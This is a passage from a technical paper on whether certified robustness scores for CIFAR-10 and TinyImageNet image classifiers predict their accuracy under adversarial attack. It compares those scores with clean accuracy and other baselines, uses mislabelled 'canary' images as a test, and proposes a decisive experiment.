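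This standard is harsh because, with many small groups, a score will fail in at least one by chance. Reporting the result for every group with an interval, including the worst one, still shows readers where the score may fail, without treating a single chance failure as a refutation.

*Position* (2025), which argues that many measures meant to predict how networks generalise are fragile, recommends auditing them directly. It says a measure should stay the same when a network is changed in ways that don't affect its behaviour. To test certified radii, researchers could add pairs of ReLUs that cancel each other, as in the constant network, and recompute the certificate. If this changes how the certificate ranks the networks, the certificate partly measures how each network's function is written.

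### Clean accuracy as a rival predictor

On the eight CIFAR-10 networks of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, certified accuracy predicts accuracy under attack much worse than clean accuracy does, even though it takes far more computation and so ought to predict better. The correlation with accuracy under attack is −0.67 for certified accuracy and 0.98 for clean accuracy. These figures and those that follow are new calculations from their table. For clean accuracy, the correlation is 0.70 at 8/255 and 0.98 for the eight TinyImageNet networks at 1/255.

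Among the six certifiably trained networks at 2/255, both predictors do extremely well, and the useful question is what certified accuracy adds. A partial correlation answers this by removing the part of each quantity that a straight line can predict from clean accuracy, then correlating what remains. With N for clean accuracy, C for certified accuracy and A for accuracy under attack, it is

(r_CA − r_CN · r_AN) / √((1 − r_CN²)(1 − r_AN²))

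The correlations r_CA = 0.9954, r_CN = 0.9893 and r_AN = 0.9919 give a partial correlation of about 0.76. That suggests a real contribution, but with six networks the 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.98, which includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5 would require about 30 independent networks.

The rankings show that the evidence behind the 0.76 is thin. Certified accuracy correctly predicts which network is more accurate under attack in all 15 pairs of the six networks, and clean accuracy does so in 14. The exception for clean accuracy is SABR and STAPS, whose accuracies under attack differ by only half a percentage point. Another random seed could easily reverse their order.

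On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy again orders all 15 pairs correctly, while clean accuracy orders only 12, and the partial correlation is above 0.99. Certified accuracy does this well because slack is at most 0.8 points for each of the six networks. The attack on these networks includes the verifier's search for adversarial inputs, so slack consists of images that the verifier couldn't decide. When the verifier decides almost all images, certified accuracy is practically a measurement of robust accuracy rather than a prediction of it.

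Clean accuracy predicts accuracy under attack well in the CIFAR-10 pool only because the pool leaves out ordinary training. Mao and colleagues' ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 91.27%, and a straight line through the other eight networks predicts that it would have 75% accuracy under attack. They don't report the actual figure, but it is likely to be low because the network is undefended.

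Suppose this network has zero accuracy under attack and zero certified accuracy. Adding it changes the correlation for clean accuracy from 0.98 to −0.28 and the correlation for certified accuracy from −0.67 to 0.33. The exact accuracy under attack matters little, since even if the network kept 40%, the correlation for clean accuracy would be only 0.06.

Clean accuracy alone is too weak a baseline when the pool of networks is varied. The type of training is a second baseline and takes no computation, since knowing that a network had ordinary training is enough to expect low accuracy under attack. A third is the accuracy measured under a short attack. Ten steps of PGD on 500 images take little computation and give a standard error of at most 2.2 points, although the result may be too high. A certificate is worth computing as a predictor only if it improves on all three baselines together.

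Researchers can test the link directly by holding out one recipe at a time. They fit a formula to the other recipes and use it to predict the held-out recipe's accuracy under attack from the easily computed measures alone. They then repeat the process with the certificate included. The certificate's contribution is the reduction in prediction error.

### Canaries as an additional test

Accuracy under attack is an average, so it can hide unusually weak inputs. Jung and Szyller create such inputs deliberately by giving wrong labels to some training images, which they call canaries. They select images that a reference network places close to its decision boundary and relabel each one with that network's second-ranked class. After training, they use a targeted attack on the canaries whose wrong label the new network has learned, to try to make it predict the original label.

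When canaries made up 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded on 91.1% of the canaries that an adversarially trained network had learned, compared with 36.8% of the test images it classified correctly. Networks trained with three kinds of adversarial training had accuracies under attack between 49.8% and 52.7%, but the attack's success rates on their canaries ranged from 64.3% to 91.1%. The comparison is not quite even, because the networks had learned between 67% and 98% of their canaries and the success rates exclude the rest.

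Two certified defences provide a small test of the radii themselves:

| Defence, with 1% canaries | Mean radius, ordinary images | Mean radius, canaries | Attack success, ordinary images | Attack success, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing (ℓ2) | 0.449 | 0.061 | 8.3% | 26.9% |
| CROWN-IBP (ℓ∞) | 0.046 | 0.009 | 15.3% | 31.7% |

In both cases, the group with smaller radii was easier to attack, and no attack succeeded within a positive certified radius. This agrees with the idea that, within one network, inputs with larger radii are harder to attack. But the comparison is between two extreme groups, so it doesn't show that this holds among ordinary images.

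Canaries also change the network under test. In the adversarially trained network, a canary rate of 1% lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 81.2%. A fair study would therefore put canaries in separate copies of its networks and report those results alongside the main results.

### A decisive experiment

The following design would settle whether certified accuracy ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks:

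1. **Networks.** Train 60 recipes, 20 each with ordinary, adversarial and certified training, on several architectures and with equal tuning. Three seeds per recipe give 180 networks.
2. **Certificates.** Run two verifiers on the same 1,000 test images at 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. Each combination of verifier and size takes at most 208 machine-days. Record the largest certifiable radius from a fast verifier as well.
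3. **Attacks.** Use AutoAttack and an attack adapted to each defence on the same images and at the same sizes. Count misclassified images as failures. Report adversarial inputs found by the verifiers separately, so that the main result doesn't share a tool with the score.
4. **Rivals.** Record clean accuracy, the type of training, and accuracy under ten-step PGD on 500 other images.
5. **Analysis.** Report Kendall's τ for the whole pool and for each type of training, with intervals from resampling recipes. With 20 recipes, a true correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92. Then measure how much the certificate reduces the error on held-out recipes.
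6. **Decision rule.** Before training starts, publish the condition for success. Certified accuracy passes at a given size if it reduces the held-out error beyond what the three rivals achieve, with an interval that excludes zero, and if it orders more than half of the pairs correctly within every type of training, counting ties as half right. If it passes only in the pooled data, it has identified how the networks were trained and has not ranked them.
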